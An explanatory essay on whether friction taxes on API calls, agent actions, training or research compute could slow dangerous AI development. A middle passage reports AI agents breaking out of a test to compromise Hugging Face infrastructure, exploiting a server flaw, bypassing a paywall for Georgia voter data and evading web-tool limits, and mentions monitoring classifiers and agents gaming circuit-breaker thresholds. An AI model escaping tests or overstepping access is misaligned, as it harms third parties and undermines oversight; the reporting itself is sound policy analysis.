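# Can taxes on automated activity slow or steer dangerous AI development?

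## What a friction tax is and which parts of AI it could be charged on

A friction tax is a charge on each unit of an activity, meant to make that activity rarer or slower regardless of how much revenue it raises. Most of what economists know about such taxes comes from finance. Governments have long taxed the sale of shares, and since the 1930s some economists have argued for using those taxes to slow trading. Since 2023, people worried about the pace of artificial intelligence have proposed similar charges on the requests that programs send to a model, the text a model reads and writes, the steps an AI agent takes, or the computing work ("compute") that developers use for training and research.

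Suppose a government added 20 cents to the cost of each hour that an AI chip runs, or a tenth of a cent to each request that a program sends to a model. Developers and their customers would pay more for the same work, and some of them would do less of it. This might slow the development of dangerous systems. The dangers are mainly those that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) classes as catastrophic: people losing control of AI systems, and severe misuse such as making biological weapons. But before any slowdown, the work could move to a country without the tax, small firms could drop harmless uses while the leading laboratories paid the tax and carried on, or engineers could combine a hundred small requests into one large one.

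### Sand in the wheels

The argument for slowing a market by taxing it goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes distinguished enterprise, which is forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life, from speculation, which is forecasting the mood of other investors. He thought that the better organised a share market became, the greater the risk that speculation would crowd out enterprise. He cited a report that on busy days in New York at least half of all trades came from people who meant to reverse them the same day. London seemed to him to suffer less, perhaps because the dealer's margin, the broker's fee and a heavy transfer tax made dealing there more expensive and ruled out much of what went on in Wall Street. He therefore suggested a substantial tax on every share transaction in the United States. The country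 already had a small one of 0.04 to 0.06 percent, according to *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice* (Burman, Gale and colleagues, 2016), so Keynes was asking for a heavier charge.

He also saw a problem with his idea. Investors are more willing to put money into a risky venture if they know they can sell later. If trading became too hard, savers might hoard their money or lend it instead, and new investment could fall along with speculation.

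James Tobin, an economist at Yale, applied the idea to currencies. *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003), a reprint of a 1978 address, repeats a suggestion he had first made in 1972 and that nobody had taken up. He argued that money crossed borders so fast that central banks could no longer set interest rates to suit their own economies, and he wanted to "throw some sand in the wheels" with a uniform international tax on every exchange of one currency for another. At a rate of 1 percent, an investor who moves money abroad and back pays about 2 percent in all. If the money sits in a foreign Treasury bill for three months, the bill's annual yield must be 8 points higher than the yield at home to make up for the tax. Over one year, 2 points are enough. Tobin expected ingenious evasion, but he argued that evasion costs money too, so some of the friction would remain.

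In 1989, two years after a stock market crash, Joseph Stiglitz and, in a separate paper, Lawrence and Victoria Summers revived the case for taxing share trades. According to Burman and colleagues, Stiglitz thought the tax was a suitable way to curb noise trading, meaning trades not based on valid information. The abstract of the Summers paper, reproduced in Klein (2009), says the tax would reduce instability from speculation, draw fewer resources into finance, and lengthen the horizons of company managers. The Summerses estimated that a 0.5 percent tax would raise at least $10 billion a year, and thought the benefits would probably outweigh the loss of liquidity (the ease of trading an asset without moving its price). But Vives (2017), in *A rationale for the Tobin tax*, credits a 1989 reply by Ross with refuting the arguments for the tax.

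### Why a small charge weighs most on frequent activity

All these proposals depend on the charge falling most heavily on people who trade often for small gains. It does so because the charge is the same for every trade, while the gain from a trade usually grows with the time the investor waits. Burman and colleagues calculate this effect for a $10,000 asset that earns 5 percent a year and is taxed at 0.1 percent when sold.

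| Time until sale | Gain before tax | Tax | Tax as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about $1 | $10.00 | 748% |
| 1 month | $41 | about $10 | 25% |
| 1 year | $500 | $10.50 | 2.1% |
| 5 years | $2,763 | $12.80 | 0.5% |
| 20 years | $16,533 | $26.50 | 0.2% |

A tax that a long-term investor would hardly notice makes a one-day trade not worth making. High-frequency trading, in which programs send, change and cancel orders within fractions of a second, has such thin margins that a very small tax would end most of it.

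The tax removes trades with a small gain per unit, whether or not they do harm, so it helps only if the harmful trades are also the low-gain ones. Davidson (1997) raised this objection to the Tobin tax in *Are Grains of Sand in the Wheels of International Finance Sufficient*, arguing that at the rates usually proposed, it would hardly deter currency speculators and would probably deter ordinary trade in goods more. Someone who expects a currency to lose 15 percent of its value next week will pay 2 percent for the round trip, while an exporter on a 3 percent margin may not.

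Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann (2022), in *Financial Transaction Taxes and the Informational Efficiency of Financial Markets*, estimated the effects of this sorting. They fitted a market model to trading data for 60 New York shares from 2017, when the United States had no such tax beyond a tiny regulatory fee, and then simulated a tax. For most shares, noise traders were more sensitive to price than informed traders, so the tax raised the informed share of trading and brought prices closer to true values, although trading volume and overall welfare fell. For a few less liquid shares, where even the informed traders knew little, the tax could drive them out instead and make prices less accurate.

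This makes a friction tax an awkward fit for AI. The AI activity most like the one-day trade is bulk automated use worth a fraction of a cent per request, such as spam, mass scraping, agents running in loops, and a good deal of harmless office work. A large training run is more like the trades of Davidson's speculator, because developers start few of them and expect a great deal from each.

### How to set the charge

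A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920, equals the harm that an activity does to other people, so that whoever pays it takes that harm into account. Suppose a developer expects a training run to earn $50 million above its costs, and the run adds one chance in a million of an accident that would cost everyone else $10 trillion. The expected harm, and so the tax, is $10 million. The developer still trains the model, and on Pigou's reasoning it should, because the gain exceeds the expected harm. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the right tax is $100 million and the developer gives up the run, but nobody can currently tell which of the two probabilities is correct.

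The inputs for calculating a corrective tax are easier to estimate in finance. Dávila, an economist at Yale, calculated a rate of 0.37 percent by assuming that 30 percent of trading volume has nothing to do with the underlying value of the assets and using other economists' estimates of how strongly trading responds to tax. Setting an equivalent rate for AI would require an estimate of how much danger each unit of compute adds. Faivre and Cen accept that such harms are hard to price, but reply that a government can deliberately set the rate low and still collect revenue. That is true, but a rate chosen for that reason may not slow AI development.

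A government could also set the tax to achieve a chosen reduction in use, without estimating the harm. It would then need to know the elasticity, the percentage fall in the quantity bought for each one percent rise in price. Suppose the price of a chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) rises by 10 percent, from $2.00 to $2.20, and a customer's purchases fall by 5 percent, from 1,000 hours to 950. The elasticity is 0.5. If it stayed at 0.5 at every price, the price would have to quadruple to halve the customer's use. At an elasticity of 2, a rise of about 41 percent would be enough. The same tax can therefore reduce one buyer's use much more than another's.

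A friction tax can be a fixed charge per unit, such as 50 cents per million tokens, or a percentage of the price. (A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill for model input and output by the token.) On a model that costs $5 per million tokens, a fixed charge of 50 cents and a tax of 10 percent come to the same amount. If the price drops to 50 cents, the percentage tax shrinks to 5 cents, while the fixed charge stays at 50 cents and doubles what the customer pays. A government that wants lasting friction in a market with falling prices therefore has good reason to prefer the fixed charge.

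But a fixed charge also gives buyers less reason to choose a cheap model. A charge of 50 cents adds 100 percent to the price of a small model that costs 50 cents, but only 2 percent to the price of a top model that costs $25. If the most capable models are also the most dangerous, the charge pushes buyers towards the more dangerous ones. Burman and colleagues describe the same pattern in share trading, where a flat fee would discourage programs that split a trade into many tiny orders but would favour shares with a high price.

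### The points where a government could charge

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts possible taxes by who pays them. Data centre operators, owners and cloud providers would pay taxes on electricity, water, property or cloud computing. Chip importers, exporters and data centre operators would pay taxes on chips. AI companies and their business customers would pay a tax on tokens. None of the 34 specifically taxes training runs, research compute, single requests or agent actions, which matter most to people who want to slow AI development. The chain below adds these four targets.

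| Point | What an official could count | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that someone sells, imports or exports | Chip traders, data centre operators |
| Data centres | Kilowatt-hours, litres of water, reserved capacity | Operators, owners, cloud providers |
| Training | Floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or chip-hours in one run | The developer |
| Research compute | Chip-hours for experiments, synthetic data and training together | The developer |
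| Inference (running a finished model) | Chip-hours spent producing output | Whoever runs the model |
| Tokens | Tokens read and written | The model provider or its customers |
| API calls | Requests that programs send to a model over the network | The model provider or its customers |
| Agent actions | Messages sent, orders placed, commands run | The business or person using the agent |

Taxed items are easiest to count near the top of the table, where they are physical and there are few taxpayers. Utilities already meter a data centre's electricity and water. But as Faivre and Cen point out, the meter can't show how much of the power went to AI. It reveals even less about the kind of AI work, because the same chip can be used to answer customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night.

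Research compute is closest to the activity that worries people, but it is hard to observe from outside. A developer that runs experiments on its own chips makes no sale, so there is no price on which to charge a percentage tax. A fixed charge per chip-hour avoids that problem, but the tax office would have to rely on the developer's own logs to learn which hours were research. A tax on training alone could also reach the many ordinary companies that train a bought model further to suit their business. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing every form of training would discourage this useful work.

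Providers record tokens and API calls for billing, which makes them convenient to tax. But those records cover only what a provider sells. A laboratory that has its own model write code or generate training data for the next one uses many tokens without billing anyone, so the law would have to cover internal use explicitly. API calls also vary in size, from a single line of text to a whole book. Agent actions have no standard unit, so opening a mail program and sending an email could count as one action or two.

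Whoever legally owes a tax doesn't necessarily bear its cost. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who legally owes the money, from the remitter, who hands it over, and from whoever ends up poorer after prices adjust. A taxed firm can reduce the taxed activity, switch to a substitute, or raise its prices. Higher prices may still serve the tax's purpose, since customers then buy less. Faivre and Cen recommend taxing close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers have safer alternatives, and upstream when the production itself causes harm that can't be undone, as with training a dangerous model.

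### Slowing, steering and raising money

A government might tax AI to slow all AI development, to steer developers from riskier to safer work, or to raise money. Lawmakers can promise all three in the same bill, but each goal calls for a different tax design.

A tax meant to slow all AI development needs a broad base and a rate high enough to discourage activity. A tax meant to steer development needs different rates for different activities, such as a charge on research compute but not on serving customers, or a credit for firms that meet a safety benchmark. Somebody then has to decide which work is safer, and firms have a reason to rearrange their activities to qualify for the lower rate. A tax meant to raise money needs an activity that continues despite the tax. Burman and colleagues estimated that a broad American tax on financial trades would raise the most, about $75 billion in 2017,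 at a base rate of 0.34 percent. Above that rate, the treasury would lose more from reduced trading than it gained from the higher rate. A finance ministry would stop at that point, but someone who wanted less trading might go higher, and a tax that stopped trading altogether would raise nothing.

### Where the views part

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what a friction tax would do to AI, mostly over matters of fact. They disagree about how much activity would fall, which depends on elasticity and on how quickly cheaper computing cancels the charge. Which activity falls matters more for safety, because a tax that cut total AI use by a tenth but didn't reduce frontier research would miss its target. Some taxed work would move to another country, another supplier, or an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Companies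 would relabel some of the remaining work, for example by recording an experiment as customer service.

The value of a delay is disputed too. A year's delay is worth less if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime and developers can use all the accumulated improvements, known as an overhang, as soon as the tax ends. It is also uncertain whether making development more expensive makes it safer. A laboratory that pays more for each experiment may plan its experiments more carefully, but it may also cut safety tests first because they bring in no revenue.

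## The case for a charge on each API call or agent action

In April 2023 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*, a reader's proposal for a small tax on every API call to a language model. Slesinsky compared it to Tobin's tax on currency exchange. He wanted to discourage people from running models in a loop or letting them "think" while idle.

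Slesinsky's argument starts from how most people used language models at the time, which was by chatting with them. In a chat, the model does nothing until a person replies, so it is "frozen most of the time". The person can think for an hour while the model can do nothing, and can close the chat if they dislike where it is going. But some people had started to run models in fully automatic mode, where a program sends the next request without waiting for a person, and Slesinsky thought this was much more dangerous.

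He did not think governments needed the tax yet. Each call to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost several cents, and that alone made idle loops expensive. But tax law takes time to write, and he was concerned about what would happen when costs dropped. The tax would then discourage idle loops in place of the high price.

Suppose the charge is 3 cents a call, and an office worker leaves an agent checking a web page every ten seconds from Friday evening to Monday morning. Over 60 hours the agent makes 21,600 calls, which cost $648. Checking every ten minutes would cost $10.80 and would probably work just as well. Someone who sends 40 chat messages in a day would pay $1.20. Like a tax on share trades, the charge falls mostly on frequent, low-value activity, which in this case is also unsupervised.

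Slesinsky wrote that such limits "won't make AI safe", but he thought they would reduce some risks better than trying to stop AI from getting smarter, because nobody can define machine intelligence well enough to regulate it.

### A minimum reaction time

Slesinsky also suggested a minimum reaction time, a delay that the provider builds into every reply. He worried that models reacting to each other in a marketplace or forum could set off a cascade like a "flash crash", a market collapse that trading programs cause within minutes. Stock exchanges have trading hours and circuit breakers (automatic halts), and some social networks limit how often an account can post, but he thought a delay at the API would be more comprehensive.

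With a delay of one second per step, a chain of 10,000 steps takes at least 2 hours and 46 minutes, which gives somebody a chance to notice it. But a thousand copies of the same agent can still send a thousand requests a second. A charge on each request makes running that many copies expensive, although it doesn't slow the single chain.

Replying to Slesinsky in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that machine speed was a worry but pointed out that trading programs had passed human speed long before. Larger models tend to run more slowly, so a minimum delay would affect them less than small, fast ones and push developers towards the larger models, which are more capable and more dangerous. Anyone running an open-weight model could delete the instruction to wait, and a trading firm that cheated would beat all the firms that didn't. The one attraction he saw was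 that a delay might greatly slow the training of new models if it also applied during training.

### Agents that work unattended

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models are rapidly getting better at skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. One instruction can now lead an agent to take a long series of steps that nobody reads as they happen, which is the situation Slesinsky feared.

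This makes his worry more pressing but weakens his remedy. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions to do a task that would take a person 20 hours and cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. A charge of 3 cents per action would add $60, or 3 percent of the person's cost. Even if the agent cost nothing to run, the charge would have to reach $1 an action to cancel the saving, which would end most of the small, harmless uses first. Models also now do much of their "thinking" inside a single call, which a charge per call doesn't tax.

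Agents have also begun to do things nobody asked for on real systems. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said this year that misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) had started to "cause new types of real-world impact". In July its models broke out of a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had run their own message board on a German wiki.

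On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described similar behaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

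Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, reported that Claude had pulled data from the state of Georgia on its own while Anthropic was using it on an internal statistics project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), a summary of press reports, an old version of the website issued access tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one to query a dashboard whose contents normally cost money. An Anthropic spokesperson told Wickert and Groves (2026), in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, that the model took only aggregate counts. Georgia officials dispute the paywall claim. The secretary of state's office said the figures were on its free public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026).

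If Anthropic's account is right, an agent got in without paying a required fee. This is weaker evidence against an API tax than it may seem, because the Georgia fee relied on a flawed website, while an API provider would meter every request itself. But Anthropic was both provider and user here, so no one would have billed it unless the law covered internal use.

### Whether a few cents would have mattered

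A charge of a few cents per action would probably not have prevented any of these incidents, because submitting a sensitive form takes very few actions. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, mentions an Anthropic model that filed 19 visa applications in August. Even if each application took fifty actions, a charge of 3 cents per action would have come to $28.50.

A higher rate would not have helped much either, because a price deters people from things they choose to do, and nobody at Anthropic chose to file visa applications. The person who sets up an agent can weigh the cost of the whole task against its value, but that estimate leaves out actions they don't expect. The charge could still reduce accidents by leading people to give agents fewer tasks. If it cut the number of tasks by 5 percent and the risk per task stayed the same, accidents would fall by about 5 percent.

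The wiki's message board, where the models answered each other, comes closest to what Slesinsky described. With a charge on each message, the total would at least have grown with the length of the exchange. The security incidents in a separate Anthropic assessment resemble his description less, because each involved a single copy of Claude that never tried to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

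Anthropic responded by blocking actions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. The classifier stops a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A tax on agent actions could also apply just before an action runs, but it would charge 3 cents and let the action proceed.

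### Charges in economies of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply the comparison with financial markets to agents that trade and bargain with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants haggle for their users at ever higher speeds. They take the flash crash of 2010 as a warning that a collapse among agents could spill over into the ordinary economy.

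The safeguards in that paper are mostly barriers and budgets. Agents could trade in their own currency, which people might exchange for a set budget of computing or real-world actions. Automated overseers would watch the market, freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction, and pass the hardest cases to human experts. Another option in the paper is to give every user the same initial amount of agent currency. This would avoid a weakness of a tax in ordinary money, which is that a rich user's agents can keep paying it.

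A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), does propose charges. It argues that human-level general intelligence may first emerge from a network of specialised agents, and that the markets where these agents trade should charge them for harm done to others. In the paper's main example, many agents share a database. An agent pays a low fee to add new, verifiable information but a high fee to add material that is 95 percent redundant with existing entries, because duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else.

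They also cite Tobin and Stiglitz in support of "micro-taxes on agent-to-agent interactions". These taxes would curb what they call agentic spam, such as brute-force haggling, rapid polling of APIs and probing for weaknesses. They don't suggest a rate, and they say the idea is "not without risks or downsides" but don't name any.

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that combine a charge with a halt. If monitoring picks up a sudden rise in transactions, the system would automatically raise transaction costs or limit API requests for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. In the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity. This suits a cascade better than Slesinsky's flat charge, because in a panic each agent has a lot to gain or lose by acting immediately, and a constant few cents would hardly hold it back. But Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to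 stay just below any fixed threshold, so they would keep the triggers hidden and changing. The operator of a private market might manage that, but a government could hardly collect a tax at a secret rate.

The same paper argues that friction can slow AI progress itself. While agents remain costly to deploy, the network of agents stays sparse, and general intelligence emerges from it later, if at all. If that cost falls to nearly nothing, the network could outgrow its safeguards. The paper is discussing the cost of fitting agents into businesses, but a tax on each interaction would push in the same direction. The tax's value depends on whether dangerous capability will come from networks, because it would do little to stop a laboratory from training one very capable model.

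A charge per call could also make agents less safe. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks add to an agent's computing costs and slow it down, so agents that run them lose business to those that don't. If an agent asks a second model to review each step, its operator would pay the charge twice per step. Lawmakers could exempt reviews, but operators would then have a reason to label more of their requests as reviews.

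### Systems that do not pay

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the most dangerous systems would never pay the tax. An AI that has escaped human control has no fixed location where a tax office could collect from it. Enforcement would also come too late, since tax authorities work far more slowly than an AI threat might develop. And a company running its own models, or a student running an open-weight model at home, makes no purchase to tax. He thought a tax that solved all these problems would need draconian monitoring of computers worldwide, and that a government would do better to tax training.

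Incidents since then support his point about in-house use. The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own evaluation, and the Georgia case during Anthropic's own project. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on 21 incidents from recent Anthropic reports, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. METR relies mostly on what companies publish, so it can't rule out much more severe incidents that the companies missed or didn't disclose. A tax office that relied on developers' logs could miss internal calls in the same way.

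The best reply is that the charge is meant for a more ordinary problem, the automation that paying customers carelessly set up and forget. Late collection is no obstacle with those customers, because the provider could add the tax to each call as it bills it, and a customer whose credit ran out would lose access at once. Mowshowitz accepts that a provider would cut off a customer who stopped paying, but notes that it would do so without a tax.

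A tax on each API call would make an agent with a fixed budget stop after fewer calls if it malfunctions. Suppose a small business gives an agent a budget of $50 and each call costs half a cent. An agent stuck in a loop makes 10,000 calls before the money runs out. With a 3-cent tax on each call, it stops after about 1,400.

Mowshowitz doubts that this would discourage many people from running such agents. He argues that API calls are rarely the main cost of an automated project, so a charge high enough to matter would be prohibitive. Thin margins are usually the result of competition between similar systems, and a small tax that all of them pay wouldn't change much. That seems right for agents doing valuable work. It is less convincing for an agent that somebody has forgotten about, because its calls are worth nothing to anyone and the bill would give its owner a good reason to switch it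 off.

A provider could stop that agent even sooner with a default limit on the number of calls. But somebody would have to choose the right limit for each kind of work, whereas a charge lets each customer decide which calls are worth making.

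## The case for taxing training and research compute

A tax on each request to a model would make customers choose which requests are worth making, but that helps only if the requests are where the danger lies. Mowshowitz thinks they mostly aren't, because each request to a finished model adds little risk. Like a minimum delay, the tax would also push developers towards more powerful models. They would pay it many times for a job done by several small models that call one another, when one very powerful model could do the same job in a single request.

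In his 2023 reply to Slesinsky, Mowshowitz proposed taxing training runs instead, with a tax that rises faster than a model's size, compute and data. If the tax grew with the square of the compute, a developer would pay a hundred times as much for a run that used ten times the compute. Training ten equally small models would incur a tenth of the tax on one model trained with the same total compute. This would give developers a reason to meet everyday needs with smaller, less dangerous models.

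He also expected training to be easier to police than the use of models, because there are fewer and larger targets. As a last resort, an official who found a model in use could ask whether anyone had paid the tax on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that governments can deny people access to compute and that the supply chain for AI chips is extremely concentrated. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax on training compute discourages the training that makes models better, which is what Mowshowitz intends.

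### A tax on parameters and data

Mowshowitz gave no formula, but two entrants in an AI governance hackathon worked one out in the same year. Their tax depends on P, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D, the bytes of data used to train it:

Tax = Φ(P, D₁) − Φ(P, D₀), where Φ(P, D) = max[f₁(P) × f₂(D) × γ − k, 0]

D₀ is the data the model had seen before the run, and D₁ is the total afterwards. The price γ varies with the type of data, and the threshold k exempts small models. The functions f₁ and f₂ set how steeply the tax rises. Because the formula subtracts what the earlier data would have cost, a developer who trains a model in ten stages owes the same total as one who trains it in a single run.

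The entrants made both functions linear, so above the threshold the tax is γ × P × D. They set γ so that a model like ChatGPT would owe $1 billion, which they estimated to be 200 times its training cost. They assumed 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, which gives a γ of about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. At that rate, a model that detects skin cancer from photographs, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents. A fee on data alone would have taxed medical imaging and genomics much more heavily, because they use large datasets, even though they pose no comparable danger.

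The arithmetic needed to train a language model also grows roughly with parameters times text, so this is close to a flat tax on training compute, whereas Mowshowitz wanted a tax that rises faster than the size of the run. The entrants considered steeper functions but worried about setting them wrongly. Suppose a government sets a fee of $1 trillion at the size it considers dangerous, and someone then finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the parameters. A linear fee would drop to $500 billion, still prohibitive, but a very steep one might fall by a factor of a million.

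A reader of the proposal objected to the comparison with carbon taxes because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, whereas the first company to train a new generation of model creates more risk than the companies that later match it. Charging $1 billion for a model at the level of ChatGPT would do little for safety once much stronger models exist. The reader suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the leading model's size, such as 30 percent, in proportion to how far they exceed it. That would concentrate the tax on the leading companies. It would also exempt followers that publish their weights, even though an open-weight model can give many more people access to an existing dangerous capability.

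### Why research compute and not only training runs

The final training run uses a small part of a developer's research compute, which also goes to failed attempts and models the company never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the three companies for which the research group Epoch AI had usable figures.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
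|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Based on the OpenAI figures, a 50 percent tax on final runs would have added about 5 percent to the company's research compute bill. The estimates of final runs' share of spending are rough. Nearly half of MiniMax's share comes from video models whose training compute Denain and Wu had to estimate with a wide margin of error. They also measured the shares in dollars. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs may account for a larger share of the computation.

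In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) puts final runs at about a tenth of research compute. He bases this on the OpenAI estimate and some evidence from Chinese companies, and notes that this evidence is thin. He isn't sure that anyone should slow AI down, but if a government decides to, he thinks it should limit research compute, because developers use it to make most of their algorithmic progress (better methods that achieve the same ability with less compute).

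A flat tax on tokens would not cover training and research. In Calero's view, loss of control and catastrophic misuse depend more on how capable the best models are than on how widely people use AI. He accepts that a token tax would slow research a little by reducing the revenue that pays for it. Faivre and Cen add that developers could respond to a tax on tokens or API calls by shifting more of their work to computing that uses neither.

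### Whether research compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the clearest version of the claim that it does. Their measure of progress is the time horizon Y, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

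Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. When training and experimental compute also grow in step, the time horizon grows in proportion to both. Halving the growth rate of research compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. They projected that models able to do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

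Growth is what counts in this model, so a one-time cut in research compute achieves little. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a tax made a laboratory growing at that rate cut its research compute by 20 percent once, the laboratory would return to its old level in about two and a half months. A tax meant to slow research for longer has to force larger cuts as the laboratory grows.

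Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model using two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, training methods stay the same while compute varies, and the time horizon rose with compute much as the theory predicts. They did not test the assumption that matters most for a research tax, which is that experiments limit progress in algorithms. They note that this assumption rules out a runaway in which AI researchers improve software without needing more chips.

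*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate whether extra thinking by researchers can replace experiments. In its baseline estimate, compute and researchers' labour substitute for each other easily. When the estimate accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly substitute at all, so a shortage of compute holds back even a laboratory with unlimited researchers.

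If AI researchers can substitute for experiments, a tax on experiments alone would push laboratories to make that substitution. But AI researchers also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts compute for both experiments and running models as inputs to better algorithms. A tax on both would still raise the cost of automated research, although that cost would fall again as each AI researcher came to need less compute.

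*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence against the claim. It lists 36 innovations that went into training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have fitted under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter used almost no compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single modern AI chip running at a quarter of its top speed could do that in about 45 hours, for around $90 at $2 an hour, so no plausible tax would have stopped those experiments.

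Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, the later work of proving an idea at scale, and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. Excluding ideas that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop new ideas was also growing about 2.5-fold each year. Calero adds that some discoveries appear only at scale. He argues that training models to reason step by step wouldn't have worked on anything as small as GPT-2, however much research compute a company had spent. A tax on research compute would therefore slow ideas that need large trials much more than ideas that need little compute, and the latter have contributed a lot.

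### Calero's design

Calero proposes a hard cap on the compute each company may use for research in a year, with a progressive tax on research compute below the cap. The tax begins only above a threshold, so small firms pay nothing, and its rate rises with the amount of compute used. The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, and the tax for harms that grow more gradually.

A separate cap limits any single training run. Without it, a company could put its whole research allowance into one run and gain a large jump in ability at once. The cap also gives some protection against cheating, because a giant training run would be harder to disguise as customer service than a thousand small experiments would be.

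Finally, a company could earn a higher cap on research by getting approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. This would give companies a reason to do safety work. The government could adjust all these limits as evidence comes in.

Calero would measure compute in operations (FLOP) because he thinks companies could more easily manipulate a count of dollars or chip-hours. The count would include failed runs. Compute would count as research if the company controls it and the output helps the company's research in some way. This includes synthetic data and requests that the company buys from someone else's model.

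He gives no tax rates, so the schedule here is invented. For readability, it states research compute in dollars, at a fixed price per operation. A company pays no tax on its first $500 million of research compute in a year, 20 percent on the amount between $500 million and $5 billion, 60 percent between $5 billion and $15 billion, and 150 percent above that. The cap is $25 billion.

| Laboratory | Research compute | Tax | Average rate | Marginal rate | Cost of one more $100 million experiment |
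|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $150 million | $0 | 0% | 0% | $100 million |
| Mid-sized | $2 billion | $300 million | 15% | 20% | $120 million |
| Frontier | $20 billion | $14.4 billion | 72% | 150% | $250 million |

The small laboratory is about the size of MiniMax. The frontier laboratory's research compute equals two fifths of what OpenAI has committed to spend on all its compute this year. A company's average rate, which is the tax divided by all its research compute, affects whether it stays in the country or in the business. Its marginal rate, which is the tax on the next dollar of research compute, affects whether it runs another experiment. The frontier laboratory would run another experiment only if it expected the experiment to be worth at least two and a half times its untaxed cost.

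OpenAI would have owed $900 million on its 2024 research compute. The schedule holds back growth because a laboratory with four times as much compute owes sixteen times the tax, but this also rewards companies for splitting up. Two laboratories with $10 billion of compute each would owe $7.8 billion together, $6.6 billion less than a single laboratory with $20 billion. Tax officials would therefore have to treat related companies as one, as Calero acknowledges.

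The safety reward also has a gap. The frontier laboratory in the table is still $5 billion below its cap, so a higher cap is worth nothing to it this year. To give the laboratory a reason to invest in safety, the government would also have to lower the laboratory's tax rate.

### Followers and high bidders

Calero concedes that a company-level cap holds back only the leaders, which lets followers catch up. For some risks this is worse than having one company far ahead, because more companies then hold dangerous models and each has rivals close behind. A progressive tax has a milder version of the same effect. Ideas also spread between companies through publications and other channels, so he thinks a field-wide limit may also be necessary.

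Catching up is expensive, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy ideas from the leaders. The leaders also copy ideas from them. A tax on the leaders would probably narrow the gap, but followers would still have to pay for many of their own experiments, and any follower that grew past the threshold would owe the tax too.

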